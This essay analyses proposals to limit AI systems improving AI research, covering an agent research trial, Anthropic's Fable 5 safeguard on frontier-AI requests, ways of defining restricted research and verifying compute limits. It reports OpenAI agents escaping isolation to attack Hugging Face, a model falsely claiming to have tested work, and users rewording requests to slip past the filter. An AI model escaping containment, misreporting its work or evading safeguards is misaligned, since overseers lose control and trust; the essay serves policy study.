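Anthropic's agents outperformed two people on a safety problem with a numerical score, but much research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without one. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's answer as a conference reviewer would.

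One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra compute for experiments and full access to the web.

The reviewers rejected both papers for reasons other than the engineering, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented hardware and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing the results, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

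The agents' judgement was much worse. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect unusual data, failed, and then argued that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly found serious faults in the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

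Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it produced nothing novel.

This is better evidence about independent research than a count of lines of code, but it covers only two questions. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also had to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by a day and ask the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already publicly known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The papers were poor enough that bias probably didn't change the verdict, though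 it could have influenced how the team chose the task and explained the failures.

Other AI-written papers have done better. Chan and colleagues cite one that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues reply that conference reviewing is a poor test, because AI can produce papers cheaply and developers can report only the successes. The paper Chan and colleagues cite was the only one of its system's three submissions to pass. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

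Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research, which needs the skill the agents lacked, and how much on raising scores on known measures. If most gains come from faster code and better training tasks, agents with poor judgement could still sustain the loop of AI improving AI research. If progress depends on choosing new directions, people remain essential, and adding more agents does not remove that need.

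The weakness may also be temporary. The AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI can judge research reliably, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. But since both papers were bad, the test could not show whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything. More reasoning effort also helped, since trial runs without it produced worse papers. However, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

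### Doubts about the people who would write the rules

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, has a different objection, though he takes the loop seriously. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he predicted that within a year or two the effective workforces of frontier developers would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. At the low end, he expects progress to speed up about as much as it did after reasoning models, with noticeably better models every month or two. At the high end, he considers superintelligence possible within a few months to a couple of years of serious automation.

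Even so, Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) argues that governments should not yet impose safety, security or testing standards on automated research. Ball doubts that officials could design them well and thinks an attempt would probably worsen the companies' current practices. He also expects more advanced AI to change which standards are possible and desirable. A detailed rule written now might force companies to keep using a bad method after a better one appears.

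Ball proposes that independent private organisations check whether companies follow their own published safety policies. He models this on financial auditing, in which private firms check companies' accounts under public oversight. He estimates that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. Federal agencies could oversee the AI verifiers, and insurers could require companies to pass a check before insuring them. Ball disclosed that he advises organisations in this field and owns a small stake in an AI insurance startup.

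Ball gives an example of why he thinks independent verification is necessary. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own safety policies. No trusted organisation existed to decide whether OpenAI had followed its policies, and the two sides argued online. Ball acknowledges that verification could fail too. It might become a box-checking exercise, or the industry might capture the verifiers.

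Ball's doubt about detailed technical standards is persuasive. If better models arrive every two months, a rule that takes a year to write will be six models behind when it takes effect. But the same pace makes waiting dangerous, so supporters of pacing want to agree on simple responses in advance. A requirement to reserve a fixed share of compute for customers is crude, but officials could enforce it without understanding the latest training method.

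His alternative also has a gap, because an audit only confirms that a company follows its own policy. A company that never promised to slow down can pass while its AI agents improve AI research faster and faster. In February, Ball called trusting the companies the best available option. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which made trust harder to defend but did not show that officials would have done better.

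### Power and delay

Special limits could also give power to whoever administers them. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could use a vague rule to favour one company. Ball warns that the cost of dealing with verifiers could keep new companies out, and that the verifiers might join established developers in lobbying for rules that discourage competitors. A company with twenty employees may not be able to afford a compliance department, which a company with billions in revenue can easily fund.

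Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research, a safeguard that is itself disputed. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, points out that such restrictions leave outside evaluators with fewer models to test. This gives developers more power, because the public has to rely more on them for evidence about how capable their research agents are.

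Howard would open the loop to everyone, which would reduce any single company's advantage but increase the number of groups running the loop. Supporters of limits reply that leaving the loop alone could concentrate power even more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could grow into a large one during an acceleration, and Chan and colleagues fear that courts, legislatures and rival states could no longer restrain whoever held that lead. The better answer to the critics is to limit companies' internal use at least as strictly as public use and have someone other than the companies administer the rule. The proposal to let only models at least nine months old help with AI research does the first of these.

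The most direct harm of limits is that they delay benefits. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring benefits such as medical cures years or decades sooner, so people who think the danger from AI is very low may object even to a short pause.

The natural frictions complicate this argument. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because laboratories need time to run experiments and manufacturers to establish supplies of specialised materials. If a drug company is waiting for an AI to find a promising molecule, a year's delay in AI research delays the drug by a year. If it already has more promising molecules than it can test, the delay may barely affect patients, and more laboratories would help them more than faster AI. Governments can support uses of AI such as drug discovery whether or not they limit AI research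 agents. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes, tax incentives, reserved compute and advance commitments to buy useful products.

### Restricting what AI can do and know

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks policymakers worry too much about intelligence, which he defines narrowly as skill in choosing promising ideas to test with a given amount of knowledge and computing. He argues that a system's effect on the world depends more on its control (the actions its tools and permissions allow) and its knowledge (what it can look up without running experiments or gaining new access).

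He expresses a system's impact as:

impact = I × K × C + K × C + C

Here I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly intelligent and knowledgeable system with a control score of 0.1 has an impact of 0.3. A system with no intelligence, half the relevant knowledge and full control has an impact of 1.5. The formula is an assumption, but it reflects the real possibility that a mediocre system that can operate a power grid is more dangerous than a brilliant one that can only answer questions.

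Luuk also simulated agents that search for useful discoveries by testing one idea after another. Suppose one idea in ten is useful. An agent that identifies a useful idea 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, succeeds in 91% of its tests. An agent that does so only 10% of the time succeeds in 19%. The better agent is nearly five times as fast. If useful ideas were extremely rare, its advantage would approach a maximum of nine times.

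Intelligence does not shorten the tests. When each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always chose well took about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk then required a slow authorisation for some discoveries. In the fast digital setting, the delay cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delay slows the better agent proportionally more because that agent wastes little time elsewhere.

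He would therefore have governments audit what AI systems connected to critical infrastructure can do, and require separate people and physical security devices to approve the most dangerous actions. He would have developers limit models to giving advice unless someone had authorised them to act, remove dangerous information from training data, and restrict what models can look up.

The simulation is less relevant to the research feedback loop than to what a powerful system might do afterwards, because AI research consists largely of digital experiments, which Luuk accepts can be fast. His simulated agents also cannot invent quicker tests or use earlier discoveries to make new ones, and real research agents might do both. Even in his simulation, less intelligent agents make slower progress in every scenario, so limiting intelligence works there too.

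Luuk replies to this last point that limiting intelligence is either too late or unnecessary. Nobody can reduce a system's intelligence fast enough if it is improving very quickly, and if it is improving slowly, there is also time to restrict its control and knowledge. He adds that a limited system would be less useful and that another developer could build an unlimited one. But a ban or a pacing rule would restrict the training of the next system, not reduce the intelligence of a running one. Developers would have to follow it before training begins, just as they would have to set up Luuk's permissions in advance.

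The attack on Hugging Face shows why permissions alone may not be enough. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got out. Luuk would say this calls for stronger barriers, since a system has to find a flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before defenders respond. He admits that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit quickly, restricting control is futile and only alignment would help. He also expects commercial pressure to erode approval steps, because companies want agents that work quickly.

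Inside an AI company, Luuk's approach would nearly amount to a limit on AI improving AI research. An agent that needs human approval to start a training run, change training code or obtain research compute cannot build its successor alone. Restricting its knowledge would be harder, because a useful research agent has to know how developers train AI systems.

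## Can forbidden AI research be told apart from permitted work?

If an agent needs approval before it changes training code, someone has to decide which code is training code. Every limit on tasks requires a similar decision. A company that must reserve compute for safety has to know what counts as safety research, and a company that is barred from using its newest model for research has to know whether repairing its data-processing software counts as research. If the definition is too narrow, AI can keep improving AI research through work that nobody classed as research, and if it is too broad, it stops a great deal of ordinary programming.

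### Where the two kinds of work overlap

Software engineering and AI research require largely the same skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, describes several sessions chosen to represent how Anthropic's staff use the model. In one that Anthropic classed as research, Claude resumed work on a pipeline for testing how well models imitate a writer's prose. It found the code, renewed an access token, installed a missing PDF program and added error handling after a crash. Programmers routinely do these tasks, and only the purpose made this session AI research.

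Some training code is easier to recognise. A program that coordinates thousands of AI chips while they adjust a model's numerical settings has few other uses. But an agent can write that program in pieces, and a piece that restarts failed jobs or moves data between machines would work just as well in a weather simulation. A filter that checks one request at a time would therefore often miss the code's purpose, which a reviewer could usually recognise from the whole project.

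Safety and capability research can also overlap in their results. Anthropic lists ways in which Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers, and several are forms of dishonesty. The model sometimes claims to have tested work when it hasn't. In one case, it reported a security flaw based on a test session in which nothing had happened. Training a model to stop doing this is safety research, but it would also make the model a better research agent.

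Safety work and work that makes AI more capable overlap only partly. One of Anthropic's engineers had Claude translate a set of safety-test prompts into six languages, which helps the company check its models but does little to make the next one more capable. A regulator could list tasks like this as permitted, but the list would leave out much of the most valuable safety work, because making a model reliable also makes it more useful.

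Efficiency work is the hardest to divide into forbidden and permitted research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released that September, reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. Customers get a cheaper product. If the saving comes from using less compute, Anthropic can also run more research agents on the same hardware.

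Making a model more efficient to run also makes it more efficient to train, because much of the computation in trial-and-error training goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. If a rule allowed efficiency research for products but forbade it for training, the same faster code would still work for both. The regulator would do better to limit how the company uses the saved compute, for example by capping its research compute, than to ask why the engineers wanted the saving.

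### The safeguard on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried to draw this kind of boundary on a large scale when it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It added a safeguard against requests that would help others develop frontier language models, such as requests for help with building pretraining pipelines or infrastructure for training across many machines, or with designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. It said it was worried about speeding up developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent precautions, though it was unsure how severe that risk was.

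In the original version, customers would not know when the safeguard was acting. Fable 5 openly handed requests about biology or cybersecurity to an older model, but it would still answer requests about frontier AI development, only less effectively. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's list of methods: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it worked, and applying extra training that alters only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

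Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, who opposes government standards for automated research, wrote that the restriction greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict its model openly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why the company had not simply downgraded AI research requests as it did requests about biology.

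Anthropic did so almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that late on 10 June, the company announced that requests caught by the safeguard would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that users would see this happen. Customers who connect their own software to the model would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. Willison would rather Anthropic dropped this category of refusals altogether.

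Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users who can see when a filter acts can reword a request until it gets through. A visible filter therefore has to cover more ground and will stop more harmless work. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that a hidden filter could be narrow and have very few false positives. The company apologised for making the wrong trade-off and warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests while it improved the filter.

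thezvi thinks the open version is better even if it acts ten times as often. Under the hidden one, anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage, so the damage would spread far beyond the 0.03%. He also gives an example of how users might get around the filter. One claimed that Fable 5 would help with his research into the inner workings of models as long as he kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". thezvi suspects that people making such claims were mostly joking or guessing. But a researcher can honestly describe many experiments either as improving a model or as reducing one of its flaws, and a filter that responds to the wording would treat the two descriptions differently.

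False alarms are hard to avoid when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose that 300 requests in every million, or 0.03%, are attempts to develop a frontier model. A filter that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would stop 270 real attempts and nearly 10,000 harmless requests. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless request in 3,700. Inside a frontier developer, where a large share of the work is AI development, the filter would instead have to pick out the permitted work.

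Nobody outside Anthropic can say how accurate the real filter was. The 0.03% was an estimate of how often the hidden version would act, not how often it would be wrong, and Anthropic's description of the visible version gives no figure for false alarms or missed requests. Anthropic published more about cybersecurity. On one test of attack skills, its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, and an agent can do a lot of work in that many turns. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered some safeguard, but the published result does not separate AI development from the other subjects.

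It is also unclear whether later models kept the safeguard. It was apparently still in force at the end of July, when Buntz described Fable 5 as deliberately limited on frontier AI research. The Fable 5.1 card's summary mentions safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but none for AI development. This is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the safeguard, because the June card's summary didn't mention it either.

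### What the safeguard let through

The safeguard applied to customers but not to Anthropic's own research. Anthropic reports that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work, and Howard proposed his rule against using the top model for frontier research in protest at this arrangement. So the safeguard could weaken the loop between companies but not the one inside Anthropic. thezvi also sees a tension in Anthropic's reasoning, because the company judged the model nowhere near able to replace its researchers but useful enough to rival developers to be worth withholding.

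Customers who triggered the safeguard still got considerable help, because Opus 4.8 is good at AI engineering. In Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI system, Opus 4.8 averaged about 33 times and Mythos 5 about 70 times. These scores are from a rerun of the test, which Anthropic did after finding that hardware differences had affected earlier scores.

The safeguard also had gaps. Kirgis and colleagues could not fully test Fable 5 as a research agent, but Buntz reports that they gave it the records of their trial runs and asked it to repair the software their research agents ran on. Fable 5 made changes, though they did not solve the underlying problems. Better tools for research agents also help AI improve AI research, but Anthropic did not include them in its examples of restricted work.

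Evaluators who had an arrangement with the company were in a better position. METR tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which focused on research and development. A developer can make exceptions like this for evaluators, but unless someone else chooses the evaluators, the developer decides who can test its model.

### Defining restricted research in law

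Anthropic could rewrite its policy in two days, but a treaty or statute has to work for much longer. Scher and colleagues define restricted research mainly by its effects, as research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. Their technical body would have to turn this definition into rules researchers could follow, and the drafters acknowledge they do not yet have good answers about the details.

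A list of forbidden topics would be the easiest rule to follow. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way, by restricting listed chemicals that people can use to make weapons. But ideas in AI move between topics. A ban on language-model research alone would have missed the computer vision work behind residual connections, which language models now use. Nobody can list a method that hasn't been invented yet, either.

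The law could instead define forbidden research by its intent. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing certain nuclear material. Such equipment often has physical features that reveal its purpose, whereas code written to train a drug-discovery model may work equally well for a general assistant. Anthropic's terms of service also define the offence by purpose, forbidding customers to develop competing models. But the company's filter had to classify requests mainly by subject, and an academic studying pretraining might send the same request as a competitor building a frontier model.

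Investigators can judge a company's intent better than filters can, because they can read its budgets, internal messages and job advertisements, and question its staff. A company that hires fifty people to build a general model will find it hard to claim that it was working on medical scans. But such evidence takes months to gather, so a rule based on intent is better suited to punishing a company afterwards than to deciding whether an agent may take its next step.

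A definition by outcome, which might forbid any research that produces a system able to automate AI research, comes closest to the danger. But researchers often don't know what an experiment will produce, and a fair law has to let them work out beforehand whether they are allowed to run it. A company could also break such a law by accident, and by then the dangerous system would already exist.

Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether the outcome has occurred. Anthropic has an internal threshold of this type, for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It used to rule this out with a set of automated tasks. Mythos 5 beat the score levels set for top human performance on all but one of them, so Anthropic can no longer use the tasks to show that a model is safely below its threshold. The company now relies mostly on its experience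 of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research is progressing, which thezvi calls "mostly a vibe check".

Regulators could judge a new method by its results, using small-scale tests outside the field it came from. If a technique for reading medical scans also made a small language model noticeably better, regulators would restrict it. Such a test might have flagged residual connections. It would also flag many harmless improvements in statistics and programming. Regulators could run it only after someone had made the discovery and perhaps told colleagues about it.

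The draft agreement partly avoids these difficulties by listing what is allowed. Medium-sized training runs may use only approved techniques, so inspectors do not have to decide whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous. Finding an unapproved method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. A list of approved techniques is much clearer than a definition of dangerous research, but it works better for training runs than for the reading, coding and small experiments that come before them. It would also block harmless new methods until someone approved them.

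### Could a developer leave the skill out?

Nobody would need to sort requests if the model could not do AI research, but there is little evidence that a developer can remove this skill and keep the model strong at programming. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of very long engineering problems, includes designing new training methods alongside speeding up a compiler and building a database server. Fable 5 ranked first overall and Opus 4.8 second.

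The hidden version of Fable 5's safeguard is the nearest thing to an experiment, because it weakened the model's research ability while the model was running. Anthropic expected it to have minimal effects on anything else, but early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and behaviour that looked like distress. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but Anthropic withdrew it within days. The company's description includes no measurement of how much research ability the safeguard removed or how much coding ability it spared. The full research ability also remained in the underlying model, which Anthropic's own staff could use.

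An ordinary model can also be worse than its predecessor at one AI engineering task while being better at something else. In the rerun of the small-model training test, Opus 4.8 achieved an average speed-up of 33 times, compared with 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, while Opus 4.7 scored 69.3%.

But Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.8 probably still had the skill and used it less consistently. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, but it usually stopped after one round of further improvements and decided that the result was good enough. Training a model to avoid AI research might similarly lower its test scores while leaving an ability that persistent prompting or a little retraining could bring back.

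Withholding knowledge, as Luuk proposes for dangerous subjects, makes sense where a weapon depends on facts that few sources contain. AI research depends more on general skills such as programming. A developer could leave papers about pretraining out of the training data, but an agent with web access could read them while it worked. Cutting off that access would make the agent much less useful for work with current software.

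Many scientists also want AI that can train models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained during the protest over Fable 5 that the restrictions would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but a model trained without the skill could not do this work for any of these users, and they would have no older model to use instead unless the developer kept one available.

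### Boundaries a regulator could use

A regulator has the best chance of telling forbidden research from permitted work if the rules apply to things people can count or identify, such as a training run or a particular model. Such rules don't depend on what anyone says the research is for, but each one leaves some work that would help improve AI unrestricted.

| Boundary | How people would apply it | What it would let through |
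|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Measure the computation | Small runs, and research by existing models |
| Approved training methods | Compare each run with a list | Gains from better data or training tasks |
| Models allowed to do research | Control staff access to each model | Research by older models |
| Compute for experiments | Meter the hardware | Better use of each experiment |
| Subject of a customer's request | Filter each request | Reworded requests, split-up projects and the developer's own research |

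The limit on training runs is weaker when agents do the research, because an agent that has already been trained can do research without further training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research.

A rule about which models may do research is more promising if it covers a whole division rather than a list of tasks. A company could bar its newest models from every account and machine in its research division, even for fixing routine bugs. This would stop some harmless work, but nobody would have to judge the purpose of each request. However, the product division could still use the newest models to build a faster data-processing tool for customers, and the researchers could then adopt that tool. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover what the research division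 takes from the rest of the company.

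## Can anyone check that the limits are kept?

A company can bar its newest models from its research division with a single instruction, but a rival or a government has to find out whether the staff obey it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that job into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the company used its chips as it declared, that the declared use was within the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the company has no hidden data centres.

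A company that wants to cheat will do so in whichever part inspectors check worst. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the company would hide a data centre, and the system would be only 40% effective. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, therefore looked for methods that cover all four parts and found six, which they call layers: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. They assume that a company and its government may be cheating together.

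### What an inspector would have to see

The evidence depends on the limit.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Every large group of chips and how much computation it did | Hide the chips or split the run between sites |
| No agents on certain research tasks | What the agents read, wrote and ran, and for what purpose | Describe the work as something else |
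| A cap on agents or their compute | How much computation went to research and how much to customers | Run research agents through customer accounts |
| Human approval | Who decided, what they read first and how often they refused | Approve everything unread |

Large training runs are the easiest to detect because a frontier run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that need a great deal of power. It also involves many people. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini.

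Research agents are much harder to detect. They run on the same chips as ordinary customer services, and a developer can spread them over many sites because, unlike the chips in a training run, separate agents don't need to exchange data constantly. The developer can also use a new model for research long before releasing it. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that substantial automation could therefore happen without anyone outside the company seeing it. Inspectors could not detect this automation by testing the public product.

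A large research workforce may also use only a small share of a company's hardware. By the figures cited earlier, 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, a tenth of what OpenAI's hardware could produce. If inspectors could account for the company's computation only to within 5%, about 5,000 agents could run on the computation left unexplained. These figures are rough, but Baker and colleagues have the same worry about power sensors, which could miss deployments smaller than their margin of error.

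### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Inspectors who could measure every training run perfectly would still have a problem, because better algorithms let a smaller run produce the same model. Suppose a banned run was R times the size of the threshold, and that each year developers need only 1/g of the previous year's compute for the same result. A permitted run can match the banned one after this many years:

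t = log R / log g

Scher and colleagues use a g of 3. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the computation their draft agreement would allow, so at that rate a developer could legally train an equally capable model after one year. For a model that took ten times the limit, this would take 2.1 years.

Estimates of g vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly gains of 1.5 times for small models, 2.5 times for frontier-sized models and about 10 times for the whole development process.

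| Size of the banned run | g = 1.5 | g = 2.5 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the threshold | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 10 times the threshold | 5.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times the threshold | 11.4 years | 5.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

A strict ban might push g towards the lower figures, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Developers confined to small runs would miss some of these gains, and the draft agreement would also restrict research into better methods. But if agents doubled the pace of that research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and each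 time in the g = 3 column would halve.

Better algorithms also mean that inspectors have to detect smaller clusters of chips. About 120 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, in three months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years about 14 chips could train an equally good model in the same time, fewer than the 16 that the draft lets anyone connect without monitoring.

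The six layers are meant for much larger projects than the draft allows. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months, 16 times the draft's limit. An agreement as strict as the draft would need more precise checks than most of the six layers are expected to provide, or would have to rely heavily on tracking chips.

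Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most capable systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. If governments needed more time, they could slow the manufacture of AI chips and perhaps restrict compute-heavy experiments on algorithms, though both would be costly.

### Finding the chips

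A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors could check it by following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using identification marks that are hard to fake and cameras that show signs of tampering. This would reveal missing chips, which might be in a hidden data centre. The register would work even if a developer divided a training run among many small sites, because the chips would still come from a factory.

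The technology is fairly simple, and data centres already use security cameras. The main gap is the chips that companies bought before the register began. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Inspectors could trace many of these older chips, but perhaps not all. A register also doesn't show what a chip is doing, so it can support a ban on large training runs but can't by itself enforce a cap on research agents.

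Satellites can help find unregistered sites, especially with infrared images that show heat. Suppliers' records may help too, since a data centre contains many specialised parts besides chips. Inspectors could also visit buildings during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues treat all these methods as supplements, because a determined state could build underground or underwater. But few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and a state that hired one of them would risk exposure because more people would know about the site.

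### Measuring what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to learn how a company uses them without learning its secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that lets one side confirm the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make this possible.

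One method combines sensors with spot checks. The company declares which models, data and code it ran, in a sealed form that inspectors cannot copy. Sensors record the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors compare these readings with what the declared work should have produced. If the chips used too much power, or the declared work took suspiciously long, the company may have been running something else.

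Next, a separate computer that both sides trust repeats random pieces of the declared work to check that the results match. If 5% of the pieces were false, repeating 60 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time. A company might invent results that still match when the work is repeated, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this. Repetition also cannot reveal work that the company never declared, so inspectors need the sensors too.

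Power readings can often distinguish training from the use of a finished model, so they are useful for checking a ban on training. They are too coarse to show whether a finished model is helping a customer or improving its successor. Financial audits might help, since auditors would notice a supposed customer that used a tenth of the hardware and paid nothing. But checking a ban on particular research tasks requires someone to examine the work itself.

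IFP suggests giving that job to an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would read the sensitive material, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have its memory wiped, which would be harder to do with a human inspector. But the AI inspector would need a workable definition of forbidden research, and nobody has written one. It would also have to resist deception by the research agents, which might be more capable than it is.

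The sensors could be simple, and technicians could add them to existing data centres. For precise results, they might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. They could instead fit one to each rack of servers, but the margin of error would be larger.

### Devices in chips and networks

The most precise method uses the AI chips. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software can keep a signed log of which model ran on which data. Such a log would be well suited to checking a rule that only models at least nine months old may do research, because inspectors would need to know which model the research division had used, but not why. But a company might disguise a new model in the chip's memory, and nobody has yet worked out how to recognise it.

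Chips could also block forbidden work, which would enforce the limits as well as verify them. But whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could use it against a competitor. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it.

Security is the biggest obstacle. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. In 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Owners usually cannot repair hardware flaws, so they might have to replace the chips if a flaw is serious. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so producing the replacements would have taken two to three years at that rate. Both annual production and the number of chips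 in use have grown since then.

A limited version already exists. The UK AI Security Institute has used these features in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot shows that two parties can use the technology when both want it to work. Using it against a government determined to break it would be much harder.

Separate devices called network taps avoid some of the security problems, because engineers can design them for security alone. A tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should have produced. Companies could add simple taps to existing equipment, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips to capture all the traffic. Taps are useless on encrypted data unless the company shares the key. They are probably better suited to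 training runs than to agents, since a tap between servers would capture little data from an agent that ran inside one server.

### Inspectors, staff and intelligence agencies

A rule that people must approve each experiment is hard to check with a sensor, because a signature doesn't prove that the reviewer read anything. Inspectors inside the company could watch the reviewers at work, ask why they approved an experiment, and compare the number of approvals with the hours available. If ten reviewers approved 2,000 experiments in an eight-hour day, they spent less than two and a half minutes on each, on average.

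Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some companies to have independent third parties on site to audit or supervise their research. They point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bank supervisors. This needs no new hardware. But a company could hide work from inspectors by moving sensitive research to another site or withholding the most useful data. Inspectors might also leak secrets. To reduce that risk, Baker and colleagues propose limiting how much information inspectors can take out, and mention physically isolating volunteer auditors as an extreme option.

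That option comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), which covers five families of possible agreements. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, notes that it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. This is the right approach for a deal between rivals, because verification has to work even when participants are dishonest.

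Inspectors could use evidence from staff sooner than any other kind. A whistleblower programme could let employees privately view some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly so that nobody could easily silence them, and earn a reward for reporting violations. Interviews could also catch people who did not intend to report anything but told inconsistent stories. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors would help, but do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

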